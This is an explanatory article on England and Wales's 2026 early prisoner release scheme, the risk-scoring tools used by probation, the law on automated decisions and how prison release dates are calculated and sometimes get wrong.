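# AI and the early release of prisoners in England and Wales

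## The early release scheme and the report that AI was boosting it

On 14 October 2026 The National, a newspaper based in Abu Dhabi, reported that artificial intelligence (AI) was boosting the British government's scheme for releasing prisoners early. The subheading of its story, *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026), gave the opposition's claim that the releases leave "more criminals laughing at victims". Under the scheme, then two weeks old, most adults on an ordinary fixed-length sentence in England and Wales leave prison after serving a third of it, instead of 40% or half. Ministers made the change because the prisons were almost full.

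"Boosted by AI" could mean that software chooses which prisoners to release, calculates the date on which each must be released, writes up their meetings with probation officers, or checks that they are at home at night. Different staff do these jobs under different rules, and evidence that a program does one of them well does not show that software can do the others well.

At about the same time, Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* covered a case study of Justice Transcribe, an AI tool that takes notes of probation meetings. The case study was by the National Audit Office (NAO), the independent body that audits government spending for Parliament. Given the timing, it may have prompted The National's headline, but no evidence links the two, and other government AI tools would fit the word "boosted" just as well. The government's list, *Prisons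 and probation*, includes software that pulls key details out of court emails so that they reach the right prison.

The headline correctly says that the UK government runs the scheme, but "UK" is misleading about where it applies. The Ministry of Justice (MoJ) is a UK department, but its agency HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) runs prisons and supervises offenders only in England and Wales. The official guidance, *Sentencing Act offence exclusions*, applies to those two nations. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own prisons and release rules.

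### Standard sentences, release points and licences

The scheme applies to the standard determinate sentence, the most common prison sentence that the courts pass. A judge sets its length in months or years. The offender serves the first part in custody and the rest in the community, and is released automatically after a set fraction of the sentence, at what is called the release point. The government's factsheet *Sentencing Bill* (2025) explains that the Parole Board, which decides whether more dangerous offenders are safe to release, plays no part.

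People released from prison serve the rest of their sentence "on licence", under conditions that the probation service sets and can enforce. A person who breaks the conditions, or whose risk rises so far that probation can no longer manage it in the community, may be recalled, or sent back to prison. For most people on a standard sentence, a recall now lasts a fixed 56 days. That rule came into force on 31 March 2026, according to *The Sentencing Act (September 2026 update)* (2026), an information sheet for people in prison by the charity Prison Reform Trust. A tougher form of recall, which can last until the sentence ends, remains for certain groups, including people charged with a new offence.

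Prisoners on standard sentences were released before the end of them long before the present scheme existed. *How will the new prison early release scheme work?*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives the usual reason, which is that prisoners who served the whole sentence inside would leave with no conditions or supervision. "Early" in "early release" means earlier than the previous release point, and the argument of the past three years has been over where that point should lie.

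### How full the prisons were

On Monday 28 September 2026, three days before the new rules took effect, prisons in England and Wales held 87,499 people, or 98% of usable capacity. Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026) took both figures from the MoJ. At that rate, usable capacity was about 89,300, which left roughly 1,800 places empty. Adult men's prisons, where most of the pressure falls, had reached 99% of capacity in the summer of 2024 and were at about 97% when the Institute for Government wrote its explainer.

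The shortage has built up slowly. The prison population has doubled in 30 years while crime has fallen. The Institute for Government attributes this largely to longer sentences, with the average custodial sentence at the Crown Court, which tries the more serious cases, over 25% longer in 2023 than in 2012. More people are also in custody awaiting trial, and more are back in prison on recall, about 13,500 in 2025 compared with 6,300 in March 2018, according to government figures. Recall matters for any early release policy because probation can recall anyone released on licence. Building more cells helps only slowly, because a new prison takes seven years on average to plan, build and open. The government aims to create 14,000 places by 2031 and has built around 3,200, according to its summary page *Fixing the prison and probation crisis*.

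Alex Norris, the Justice Secretary, said that without a change England and Wales would run out of prison places by October or November 2026, the Law Gazette reported. The Institute for Government, which is outside government and critical of parts of the scheme, also gives November. During a shortage in 2023 and 2024, the authorities held prisoners in police cells and bailed some defendants who would otherwise have waited for trial in custody. In a worse shortage, the police would have nowhere to put the people they arrest.

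### From a half to 40% to a third

Governments of both main parties have dealt with this by releasing prisoners earlier. One scheme, which began under the Conservatives and continued into Labour's first months, freed 13,325 prisoners early between October 2023 and September 2024, according to the BBC's *Nearly 40,000 prisoners released early under government scheme*. Labour replaced it with a lower release point. From 10 September 2024, eligible prisoners who would have left halfway through a standard sentence left at 40%. The change applied first to sentences of under five years, then from 22 October to sentences of five years or more, according to the MoJ's *Standard Determinate Sentences SDS40 release data*.

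The 40% rule was an emergency measure. The Sentencing Act 2026, which became law on 22 January, is meant to be the permanent solution, and it lowers the release point again, to a third of the sentence. The successive rules work out as follows for an 18-month sentence and, for comparison, a six-year one.

| Release point | When it applied to most standard sentences | Custody on an 18-month sentence | Custody on a six-year sentence |
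|---|---|---|---|
| A half | Until September 2024 | 9 months | 36 months |
| 40% | From September 2024 | 7.2 months | 28.8 months |
| A third | From October 2026, in stages | 6 months | 24 months |

Moving the release point from 40% to a third of the sentence means that a person serving 18 months is released about 36 days earlier. Some offences never moved to 40%, however, and a prisoner with the same sentence who was still on the halfway rule is released the full three months earlier.

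Other prisoners gain less than the table suggests, or nothing. Until September 2026, some could leave before their automatic release date on home detention curfew, which requires them to wear a tag and stay at home at set hours. HMPPS stopped routinely offering this to adults from 2 September, reasoning that the new model replaces it. The Prison Reform Trust warns prisoners that anyone who expected to leave on curfew after that date may now leave later than planned, even with the lower release point.

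### How the progression model works

The government calls the new arrangement the progression model. It applies to adults on standard determinate sentences unless their offence is on a list of exclusions. It divides each sentence into three stages.

Custody comes first, and for most people it now lasts a third of the sentence. A period of "intensive supervision" in the community follows, up to the two-thirds mark. During this period the person sees a probation officer regularly and normally wears a tag. Probation also has new powers to ban people on licence from driving, from pubs and clubs or from public events, and to test them for drugs whether or not they have a history of using them. In more serious cases, it can confine someone to a defined area, which the Act calls a restriction zone. In the last third, the licence still applies and a breach can still lead to recall, but routine supervision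 stops for most people. An 18-month sentence therefore means six months in custody, six under supervision and six on licence without regular appointments.

Some people stay under supervision to the end, including anyone whom probation staff assess as a high or very high risk of serious harm, people with terrorist connections, adults named in a child protection plan, and people whom the police, prisons and probation manage jointly under multi-agency public protection arrangements. Clinks' *Sentencing Act implementation progression model* notes that probation can bring others back under active supervision if their circumstances change.

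Prisoners serving longer standard sentences for serious violent or sexual crimes have a later release point. The Prisoners' Advice Service's *Further early releases planned following passing of Sentencing Act* describes them as people serving more than four years for such offences. They used to be released after two thirds of their sentence and are now released after half, unless their offence is excluded. A six-year sentence then means three years in prison, two under supervision and one on licence.

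Only misconduct can push the release date back. A prisoner accused of seriously breaking prison rules goes before an independent adjudicator, who can add days to the time in custody. The maximum for one incident doubled in September 2026, from 42 days to 84, and there is no cap on the total. This is a heavy penalty on a short sentence. Our 18-month prisoner reaches the one-third point after about 183 days. Adding 84 days moves release to about day 267, which cancels most of the gain from the new rule, since the old halfway point was day 274.

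The government has overstated this. The Prime Minister's Office said in a press release, *Rape, serious child sex and grooming offences barred from sentencing changes* (2026), that the model "will end automatic release for badly behaved offenders" and that those who break the rules face spending their whole sentence locked up. The first claim misstates the default, because release stays automatic and a prisoner does not have to show good conduct, finish a course or persuade anyone to grant it. The second is arithmetically possible, but an adjudicator would have to impose the maximum five times to keep someone in for all of an 18-month sentence, and eighteen times for a six-year sentence.

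Ministers originally spoke of "earned" progression, as the Independent Sentencing Review had recommended in 2025. The Institute for Government thinks it better to describe the result as release that a prisoner can lose through misconduct. It says the scheme differs from the original idea because prisoners have too little access to work and education to earn release fairly, and because the government needs to release nearly all eligible prisoners to free enough cells.

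### Who is excluded

The model excluded more than 18,000 prisoners from the start because of the type of sentence they are serving. They include people serving life sentences and people on extended determinate sentences, which courts give to violent and sexual offenders they judge dangerous. Norris (2026), in *Implementation of the Sentencing Act*, a letter to the House of Commons Justice Committee, explained that an offender on an extended sentence serves at least two thirds of the custodial term, and leaves before the end of it only if the Parole Board finds that the risk can be managed safely in the community. The model also excludes people sentenced as children.

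The further exclusions were a late political decision. Keir Starmer's government brought in the Act and planned the first releases for 2 September 2026. Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in the summer, and within days he paused the plan and ordered a review. On 4 August his government removed rape, serious child sexual offences and grooming offences from the model and delayed the start to 1 October, partly to give probation staff time to prepare.

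On 30 August, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) announced that the government would also exclude all forms of manslaughter, causing death by dangerous driving, causing or allowing the death of a child, and older sexual offences such as indecent assault. Burnham said he had wanted to exclude more people but could not do so without risking the collapse of the prison system within months.

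The full list, *Sentencing Act 2026 Offence Exclusions* (2026), covers many more crimes than the press releases mention. It includes child cruelty, infanticide, complicity in another person's suicide, causing death by careless cycling and an offence under the Dangerous Dogs Act, as well as attempts and conspiracies. Exclusion only denies a prisoner the earlier release date, so someone serving a standard sentence for rape has the same release point as under the old law.

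Before August the government expected about 6,000 early releases by June 2027. The exclusions cut that to about 4,500, a reduction of about a quarter. Estimates of the exclusions' effects are reasonably consistent with this. The Institute for Government attributes around 1,000 of the reduction to the first announcement, the government said the second removed "hundreds more", and the MoJ estimates that 1,400 people lost eligibility. The MoJ figure comes from an analysis that Neilson summarised for the Howard League, a penal reform charity, in *Early release and the progression model*.

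### How many people leave, and when

Prisoners already serving sentences when the law changed are moving to the new release points in ten groups, or tranches, starting with those serving the shortest sentences. The Prison Reform Trust lists the dates and gives the sentence lengths in days, which are rounded to years below.

| Rules apply from | Length of sentence | Roughly, in years |
|---|---|---|
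| 1 October 2026 | Under 575 days | Up to 1.6 |
| 13 October 2026 | 575 to 882 days | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 10 November 2026 | 883 to 1,162 days | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| 8 December 2026 | 1,163 to 1,561 days | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| 12 January 2027 | 1,562 to 2,121 days | 4.3 to 5.8 |
| 9 February 2027 | 2,122 to 2,758 days | 5.8 to 7.6 |
| 9 March 2027 | 2,759 to 3,283 days | 7.6 to 9 |
| 13 April 2027 | 3,284 to 3,654 days | 9 to 10 |
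| 11 May 2027 | 3,655 to 4,396 days | 10 to 12 |
| 8 June 2027 | Over 4,396 days | Over 12 |

The rule starts to apply on these dates, but many of the people it covers leave later. An 18-month sentence, about 548 days, falls in the first tranche. The new rule moves release from 40% of that sentence (7.2 months) to one-third (six months). A prisoner who had served six and a half months on 1 October would have left that day, while one who had served four months would have had two more to go. Anyone who had served more than 7.2 months was already out under the old rule. The first day's releases were therefore limited to people between the new and old release points, so they were few compared with a prison population of more than 87,000.

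About 700 people left prison on 1 October. The second round opened on 13 October. Eastern Eye's *Why 650 More Prisoners Are Being Released Early in the UK* (2026), published the next day, put it at 650 people and also reported a Conservative demand for figures on reoffending. The two October rounds account for about 1,350 of the expected 4,500 people, which leaves about 3,150 for the eight rounds from 10 November to 8 June, or just under 400 a round on average. The November round, for sentences of roughly two and a half to three years, may have differed from that average, because the size of each round depends on who is in prison at the time and for how long.

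*Estimated progression model tranche release volumes* (2026), the MoJ analysis behind the 4,500 total, estimates only how many people will leave on the first day of each tranche. It therefore excludes the prisoner in the example who had served four months on 1 October. That person will still get out about 36 days sooner than under the 40% rule, and most people who receive a standard sentence from now on will also get out sooner. The 40% scheme gives an idea of the difference between first-day and total releases. Arab News reported that about 1,700 and 1,000 people were freed on its two opening days in 2024, and the BBC later counted nearly 40,000 people released early under the scheme overall.

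On 14 October, after both of that month's rounds, the prisons were still almost 98% full. Neilson points to official projections of between 98,000 and 103,600 prisoners by March 2030, far above present capacity, and argues that the model could only ever give the government a few more years. But those projections, published as *Prison Population Projections*, don't account for the Sentencing Act, which was still a bill when statisticians made them, so they are projections of demand without the relief the Act is supposed to bring. Still, the late exclusions keep in prison about 1,400 people whom the original plan would have released by June 2027, and the Institute for Government expects that demand for places may exceed supply until at least late 2027, even with the reforms and the new building.

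## Whether AI decides who is released

AI does not choose who leaves prison early under the progression model. The release point and the list of excluded offences determine this, and staff predictions about whether a prisoner will reoffend do not change the release point.

"Decide" can mean several things, though, and prisons and probation have an example of each, or something close to it.

| How the matter is settled | What settles it | Example |
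|---|---|---|
| A rule in statute | The offence, the sentence and the calendar | Release after a third of a standard sentence |
| A discretionary decision | The judgement of a person or panel | Parole Board release from an extended sentence, or a recall |
| A decision informed by a score | A person who has a calculated estimate of risk to hand | How closely probation supervises someone after release |
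| A decision by software alone | A program's output, which nobody examines | Nearest case: the automatic sorting of new prison cases by the resources they need |

Officials use judgement rather than a formula both before and after the release rule applies. An adjudicator can add days for misconduct before release, and probation can recall the person afterwards. Ministry of Justice figures for October to December 2025 show that adjudicators rarely added days, doing so in 1,838 of 70,275 outcomes of prison disciplinary hearings, or about one in 38. In the same three months probation recalled people 14,349 times, up 38% on a year earlier, which was almost as often as prisons released people from sentences (14,643).

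Official documents describe no AI role in selecting prisoners for release. *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice*, a letter from the Chief Probation Officer, Thornden-Edwards (2026), to the charity network Clinks, bases eligibility only on type of sentence and offence. The UK government's roadmap for prison and probation technology lists changes to more than 20 digital systems to support the new rules on release, licence and recall. The AI uses it lists for prisons and probation are reading court emails, linking prisoners' records and transcribing meetings. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper by McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) for the watchdog HM Inspectorate of Probation, found only limited use of AI in the service. It lists an AI search function for case notes, trials of Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT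 Enterprise, and Justice Transcribe.

The government could have an undisclosed tool for choosing whom to release, but it would have little use, because the Act gives nobody discretion over who is released at the one-third point. Software does help staff calculate release dates, and a mistake in that calculation can free the wrong person, but this would be an error in applying the rule, not a decision by AI about whom to release.

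### Where risk scores come in

Because the release rule ignores individual risk, risk assessment is used mainly after release. Since 1 October 2026, probation has placed people in "supervision packages". Thornden-Edwards writes that these tie the intensity of supervision more explicitly to assessed risk, need and likelihood of reoffending, which staff judge with the help of assessment tools. According to Clinks' *Probation reforms*, the new system has seven tiers, each with a maximum number of contacts, whereas the old one set minimums. Probation will also rely more on statistical predictors to identify the people at highest risk.

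The assessment matters most in the last third of the sentence, when routine supervision stops for many people but continues for those whom probation considers most likely to reoffend. For a person serving 18 months, continued supervision means six more months of appointments, and missing one can be a breach of licence. The score could therefore make a return to prison more likely, even though it had no influence on the release date.

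Licence conditions depend less directly on scores. For instance, probation can impose a restriction zone only in certain cases, such as those of serious violent or sexual offenders sentenced to at least 12 months. It must also consider the zone necessary and proportionate to manage risk. An officer might cite a score to justify the zone, but no score triggers it. Tagging doesn't require a score because it is the default after release.

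The closest thing to a decision by software alone is administrative. When a court passes a prison sentence, the probation service has to work out whether the case needs "enhanced" or "normal" resources, which helps determine when responsibility moves from prison staff to a community officer. Staff used to do this by answering a set of questions. Under HMPPS's *Interim Guidance on Case Allocation processes* (2026), software now calculates the result from risk scores and other data already in the case management system, and recalculates it whenever that data changes. Court teams are still responsible for allocating the case.

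Under the same guidance, staff must lock the assessment record before they update a person's risk level in the case system. Otherwise, an old and incorrect risk level can overwrite the new one. This error comes from two databases exchanging information in the wrong order and does not involve AI.

### How OASys produces a score

Most of the scores come from the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prisons and probation have used since the early 2000s. The campaign group Statewatch obtained figures showing 9,420 assessments in a single week and published them in an April 2025 article, *UK*. OASys holds answers to more than 200 questions. In a full assessment, a member of staff works through the person's offending history and circumstances, including accommodation, work, alcohol use, emotional well-being and attitudes. Many people never have a full assessment, and for them staff rely on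 scores that need only basic facts about the person and their record.

OASys includes formulas that predict reoffending and a Risk of Serious Harm assessment made by trained staff. In this assessment, staff take a predictor score into account but use their own judgement to rate how likely the person is to do something life-threatening or traumatic, on a scale from low to very high. A high or very high rating is one of the reasons a person stays under supervision in the last third of the sentence.

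The predictors estimate the probability that someone will commit a proven reoffence, meaning one that leads to a conviction or caution, within one or two years. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, a study by MoJ analysts, explain that the violence predictors use logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Analysts take records of past offenders, see who reoffended, and calculate a weight for each factor. To score a new person, the computer multiplies each factor by its weight and adds up the results:

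z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the person, such as age or number of previous convictions, and each b is a weight. The computer then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To take an invented example, if someone's total is −0.4, the formula gives a probability of 40%. If one more previous conviction added 0.2 to the total, the probability would rise to 45%. The weights are the same for everyone until analysts revise the formula, so two people with identical entries get identical scores. The MoJ's analysts have also limited the criminal history factors to counts that staff could do in their heads.

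The oldest of these tools still in wide use is the All Reoffending Predictor, long known as the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, or OGRS. It estimates reoffending of any kind, using only facts that cannot change during a sentence, chiefly age, gender and criminal history. Other predictors add facts that can change, such as drinking or unemployment. The Risk of Serious Recidivism score, or RSR, estimates the chance of a serious violent or sexual offence by adding together separate predictions for serious non-sexual violence, contact sexual offences and offences involving indecent images of children. HMPPS now calls this score CSRP, and since February 2026 staff have had to calculate it inside OASys, according to HMPPS's instruction on allocating cases, *PI 05/2014* (2026).

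The MoJ is replacing OASys with a digital service called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). The sentence-planning part went live nationally in April 2026, and McClory-Tiarks and colleagues expected the rest to follow that year. ARNS still uses the statistical predictors, so the change of system does not by itself mean that machine learning produces the scores. The new system may make it easier to add AI later.

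Prisons have their own score, the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which uses age and past behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents a prisoner is likely to be involved in over the next year. Staff use it when choosing a prisoner's security category, which affects the kind of prison where the prisoner is held. The score does not affect the release point.

### Statistical formulas, machine learning and the AI Action Plan

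Whether these formulas count as AI depends on who defines it. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues write that OASys does not incorporate AI, although their paper lists statistical prediction models among the technologies it treats as AI. Statewatch calls OASys an AI system. The MoJ's description of "non-generative AI", which the Prison Reform Trust (2025) quoted in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, includes statistical models. By that definition, AI has informed the supervision of released prisoners for more than twenty years. Most readers of a headline about AI will think of something newer, but under either meaning, AI does not select who is released.

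The description comes from the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice*, a three-year strategy published on 31 July 2025. Its three priorities are to strengthen the department's AI foundations, build AI into its services, and invest in staff and partnerships. The department looks for promising tools, tries them on a small scale and expands those that work, an approach it calls "Scan, Pilot, Scale". The first year was for giving staff productivity tools and running pilots, the second is for expanding the successful pilots, and the third is for integrating AI across the system. The law firm Peters & Peters (2025) considered the plan restrained rather than radical.

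For probation, the ministry proposed to automate routine tasks, plan resources, personalise rehabilitation and use AI-enabled predictive tools in risk assessments. A year on, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues judged that its progress was modest and confined to administration. Of the four proposals, the predictive tools would come closest to decisions about a person's liberty. The Independent Sentencing Review, whose ideas shaped the Sentencing Act, wanted to go further in that direction, using AI to analyse a person's behaviour and compliance record to help judge whether a community sentence would suit them.

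The MoJ has already tested newer methods of predicting risk. Setchi and colleagues studied 274,811 people who had at least one conviction and one completed OASys assessment before 2015. About 4.2% were convicted of serious non-sexual violence over the following nine years. The team compared several types of model for predicting these convictions, using more than 1,500 variables from prison, probation and police records, and recommended that the MoJ consider Explainable Boosting Machines for future predictors. This type of model learns a separate curve for each factor and adds the curves together. It can pick up more complicated patterns than a fixed weight can, and an analyst can still see how much each factor contributed to a score. The team also found that data on a person's behaviour in prison could improve the predictions. Local police data added nothing significant, but the two police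 forces involved could supply it for under a tenth of the people studied.

The project became public in April 2025, when the Guardian reported that the UK was creating a tool to identify the people most likely to kill. The ministry replied that this was research, that no such tool was in operation, and that the study did not recommend immediate changes to practice. The published study is consistent with that reply, but it also recommended using new tools in the next generation of risk predictors, so the critics were right that the work might lead to an operational tool.

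### How accurate the scores are

The MoJ's own analysts carried out the most thorough published check of the formulas, *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024). They followed 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left custody on licence in the second half of 2018, and compared each person's predicted risk with that person's offences over the next two years, according to police records.

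The analysts tested each predictor's calibration and discrimination. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the people in a group given a 40% risk reoffend. It has good discrimination if people who reoffend have higher scores than those who do not. The analysts measured discrimination with Harrell's C-index, which is the probability that a person who reoffended had a higher score than someone who did not, or who did so later. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

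OGRS3, the version of the general predictor then in use, had a C-index of 0.736, meaning that it ranked about three in four pairs of offenders correctly. It overestimated the reoffending rate, which was actually 45%, by 3.8 percentage points.

| Predictor | What it estimates | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3 | Any reoffending | Good | Good |
| OVP1 | Any non-sexual violence | Good | Acceptable |
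| RSR | Serious violent or sexual offences | Slightly too low | Good |
| OSP/C | Contact sexual offences, for men with a sexual offending history | Far too low | Acceptable |
| OSP/I | Indecent image offences, for the same men | Much too low | Excellent |

The two sexual offending predictors were the weakest. They underestimated how many men would reoffend, a more dangerous error than overestimating. HMPPS responded by introducing revised versions of both.

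Even a good ranking leaves much uncertainty about any one person, especially when the offence is rare. Only 2.1% of the sample committed a proven serious offence within two years. Among men in OSP/C's very high risk band, 8.3% committed a proven contact sexual offence. That is about ten times the rate in the low band, but more than nine in ten men in the top band had no such proven offence. Such a score is a sensible reason to see someone more often, but it would be a poor basis for choosing whom to keep in prison.

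The age of the formulas is also a problem. Analysts built OGRS3 from data on people who entered the community in the first three months of 2002. They developed a successor in 2009, but because of pressure on resources, HMPPS had still not introduced it when the study came out in 2024. The successor ranked newly released people no better, but it took account of the time a person had spent in the community without reoffending, during which the risk falls.

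OGRS3 ignores the time someone has already spent in the community. When Craik and colleagues applied it to everyone on probation at one moment in June 2018, many of whom had been in the community for a while, it overestimated reoffending in the high risk band by 17 percentage points. The progression model now requires probation to assess people's risk partway through a sentence. Someone serving six years reaches the last third two years after release. If probation relied on a score that ignored those two years, it would tend to use officers' time to keep supervising people whose risk had already fallen.

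### Ethnic differences and the charge of bias

Craik and colleagues also broke the results down by ethnic group. In general, the predictors ranked Black people and people of mixed ethnicity less accurately than White and Asian people. But among people with a full OASys assessment, the analysts found at most negligible gaps between predicted and actual rates of general reoffending for any ethnic group. The actual rates below come from the study's technical appendix, the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024).

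| Ethnic group | People in the sample | Any proven reoffence in two years | Serious proven reoffence in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4,251 | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| Black | 5,591 | 47.6% | 3.1% |
| Mixed | 2,677 | 52.3% | 3.8% |
| White | 59,834 | 47.7% | 2.1% |
| Not known | 7,938 | 26.5% | 1.1% |

Black and White people had almost the same overall rate of proven reoffending, so a well-calibrated general predictor should give the two groups similar scores on average. Their rates differ more for serious offences. The largest minority category in the table is people with no recorded ethnicity, who reoffended far less than everyone else. More complete recording could raise or lower the other groups' rates.

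These tests do not settle whether the scores are fair, because they measure proven reoffending. *Behind the numbers*, a critique of OASys by the researchers Hamilton and Ugwudike in Police Professional, cites evidence that police data is skewed against ethnic minorities. If the police stop and charge Black people more readily for the same behaviour, Black people will have longer criminal records and therefore higher scores. They will also have more proven reoffences, which will appear to confirm the scores, so a biased predictor can still pass a calibration test. Removing ethnicity from the inputs would not remove the bias, because other facts, such as the number of past convictions, can stand in for ethnicity.

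The MoJ's main answer is that the formulas reduce bias. Its analysts argue that officers using only their own judgement would differ from one another, whereas a formula treats the same facts in the same way. They also say that staff always combine the score with professional judgement. Setchi and colleagues cite supporting research from more than 30 countries, in which structured, data-driven tools predicted violent reoffending better than clinical judgement alone. But a consistent formula can still produce a wrong score if the facts are wrong, and critics complain about the facts at least as much as about the formula. A former prisoner told Statewatch that the system was a case of "garbage in, garbage out". The Prison Reform Trust knows of prisoners who struggled to have false or outdated information removed from their OASys reports, and of staff who copied errors from one report into the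 next.

Critics have also asked for independent evaluation. The ministry told Hamilton and Ugwudike that this raised data protection problems, because outsiders would need personal data, including ethnicity. That objection is weaker now that approved researchers can study de-identified OASys assessments from 2011 to 2023, which include ethnicity and risk scores. ADR UK's *New assessment data to give insights into complex needs of offenders* announced the dataset. Researchers can use it to check the ministry's figures, although it does not cover offences that never led to a conviction.

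### The law on automated decisions

UK data protection law treats decisions made by software alone differently from decisions that software only informs. For years, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, largely prohibited organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects solely by automated means. Freshfields explains in *UK data reforms unpacked* that "solely" means without meaningful human involvement.

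The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decision-making. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as a person's health or ethnicity.

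Prisons and probation do much of their work under a separate regime, in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It covers the police and other public bodies when they use personal data for law enforcement, which includes carrying out criminal penalties. Calculating a release date and recalling someone to prison probably both fall under it. The 2025 Act loosened this regime as well. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* that law enforcement bodies may now make significant automated decisions about people in more circumstances, if safeguards are in place. The body must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. It can set those safeguards aside for reasons such as public security, but a human must then reconsider the decision.

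Part 3 has a stricter rule for sensitive data, which could matter for risk scores because some of the MoJ's predictors use health information, such as whether a person is having psychiatric treatment. Probation would need the person's explicit consent or specific legal authority to make an important decision from such a score without human involvement. The ministry's current position is that a score is never the only basis for a decision about an offender, which keeps the predictors outside these rules as long as the officer's judgement is real. An officer who always accepted the score would weaken that position.

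The government also publishes transparency records, which describe the algorithmic tools that public bodies use and how those tools affect decisions. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) sets out the policy that made these records mandatory for central government departments. A tool that selected prisoners for release would be an obvious candidate for a record, unless one of the policy's exemptions applied. In its record for the Violence in Prisons Estimator, the ministry mentions a thorough evaluation of bias, but the Prison Reform Trust complains that the record includes neither the analysis nor the results, so readers cannot check the evaluation for themselves.

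### Two test cases

If software proposes a release date and a clerk approves it without reading it, the approval would probably not count in law as meaningful human involvement, because the clerk did not consider whether the date was right. The decision would then be automated, and since February 2026 the prison could make it lawfully if it provided the safeguards.

Those safeguards help more when a mistake keeps someone in prison too long than when it releases them too early. If the software applied the 40% rule to someone serving 18 months who qualifies for release at a third, the prison would hold that person for about 36 days too long. The prisoner would have good reason to contest the date and a right to have a human look at it. If the software instead missed an exclusion and gave a date that was too early, the prisoner would have little reason to complain. The rules in Part 3 cover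 decisions with an adverse effect on the person whose data it is, so they don't help a victim who learns that the offender is out. Protection against that mistake has to come from the prison's own checks. In both situations, the Sentencing Act determines the correct date, even if the software gives a different one.

Suppose AI writes a summary of a probation meeting, and a manager relies on it when deciding whether to recall someone. The summary records that the person missed two appointments but leaves out that they had rung beforehand to say they were in hospital. The manager reads the summary, considers it carefully and orders a 56-day recall.

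This is a human decision by any ordinary test, and the rules on automated decisions would probably not apply. Yet the software may have done more harm here than in the case of the careless clerk, because anyone can check a release date against the Act, while a recall depends on a judgement about facts, and the manager had the wrong facts. Other parts of data protection law still require probation to keep personal data accurate and, as far as possible, to separate facts from opinions. The person can also ask for an error to be corrected, but the correction could easily arrive after most of the 56 days had passed. The manager would have done better to check the original recording or ring the person before ordering the recall.

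## Calculating release dates and preventing mistaken releases

The Sentencing Act sets the release point as a fraction of the sentence. Staff in each prison's Offender Management Unit, which keeps sentence records and prepares releases, turn that fraction into a date. An ordinary computer program now does much of the arithmetic, and AI has begun to sort the court papers on which the arithmetic depends.

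*Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026) traced the release process from the courtroom to the prison gate. Dame Lynne Owens, a former head of the National Crime Agency, carried out the review for the government after a mistaken release in October 2025 that made national news.

### How staff work out a release date

The process begins in court, where the judge passes sentence. A clerk records the sentence in the court's case system and issues a warrant, which sets out for the prison what the court ordered. If the person spent time on bail under a tagged curfew, court staff first work out how many of those days count towards the sentence.

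The prison then works out the total length, which takes some care because many people receive several terms at once. Concurrent terms run at the same time, while consecutive terms run one after another. Terms of four months and eight months therefore make a 12-month sentence if they are consecutive, but an eight-month sentence if they are concurrent and start together.

Next, staff choose the release point. They check the type of sentence and the offences against the exclusions, and until June 2027 they must also check whether the new rule has started for a sentence of that length. They subtract the days the person spent on remand (in custody before trial or sentence) and add any days an adjudicator has imposed for misconduct. Each day on remand can count only once, so if the person has two sentences, staff must divide the days correctly between them.

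The calculated release date is still provisional, because the person may also be held under another sentence, a recall from an earlier one, a remand warrant in a separate case or a deportation order. Staff look for these again in final checks two days before release.

Take a three-year sentence, about 1,095 days, for someone who has already spent 60 days on remand.

| Release point | Days to serve in total | Days left after subtracting remand |
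|---|---|---|
| A third | 365 | 305 |
| 40% | 438 | 378 |
| A half | 548 | 488 |

Using one third instead of 40% moves the release date by 73 days, and missing an exclusion that keeps the offence at the halfway point moves it by 183 days. The correct fraction also depends on the date, because sentences of this length moved to the one-third point only on 10 November 2026. If staff had applied the new rule on 15 October to someone who had just served the 305 days, that person would have left 26 days too early. Staff who kept using 40% after 10 November would have held the prisoner for up to 73 days too long.

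Even converting a sentence into days can go wrong. Courts pass sentences in days, weeks, months and years, and months differ in length, so the total number of days in consecutive terms can depend on how staff convert them. Owens recommended that the Ministry of Justice and the judiciary consider standard lengths for each unit, or having judges announce the release date.

In November 2025, staff who calculate release dates had more than 500 pages of guidance to work through, according to the UK government's *Deputy Prime Minister announces new measures to bear down on releases in error*. Owens reports that about 70% of the case administrators in post that month had completed the basic course in sentence calculation and 57% had completed the advanced course.

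### What counts as a release in error

A person who leaves prison after a third of their sentence under the progression model leaves lawfully, even if that may seem early to a victim. In its annual digest of prison statistics, HMPPS (2026) counts a release in error only when someone who should have stayed in custody leaves and nobody caused the mistake on purpose, so it treats a prisoner getting out by posing as a cellmate as an escape. HMPPS also excludes cases in which the prison correctly followed a court order that court staff had recorded wrongly.

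Figures collected by the House of Commons Library show between 31 and 72 releases in error each year from 2006–07 to 2021–22. The number then rose to 81 in 2022–23, 115 in 2023–24 and 262 in 2024–25. The 2024–25 figure was equivalent to about 0.5% of the 57,000 people whom prisons correctly released that year at the end of their time in custody.

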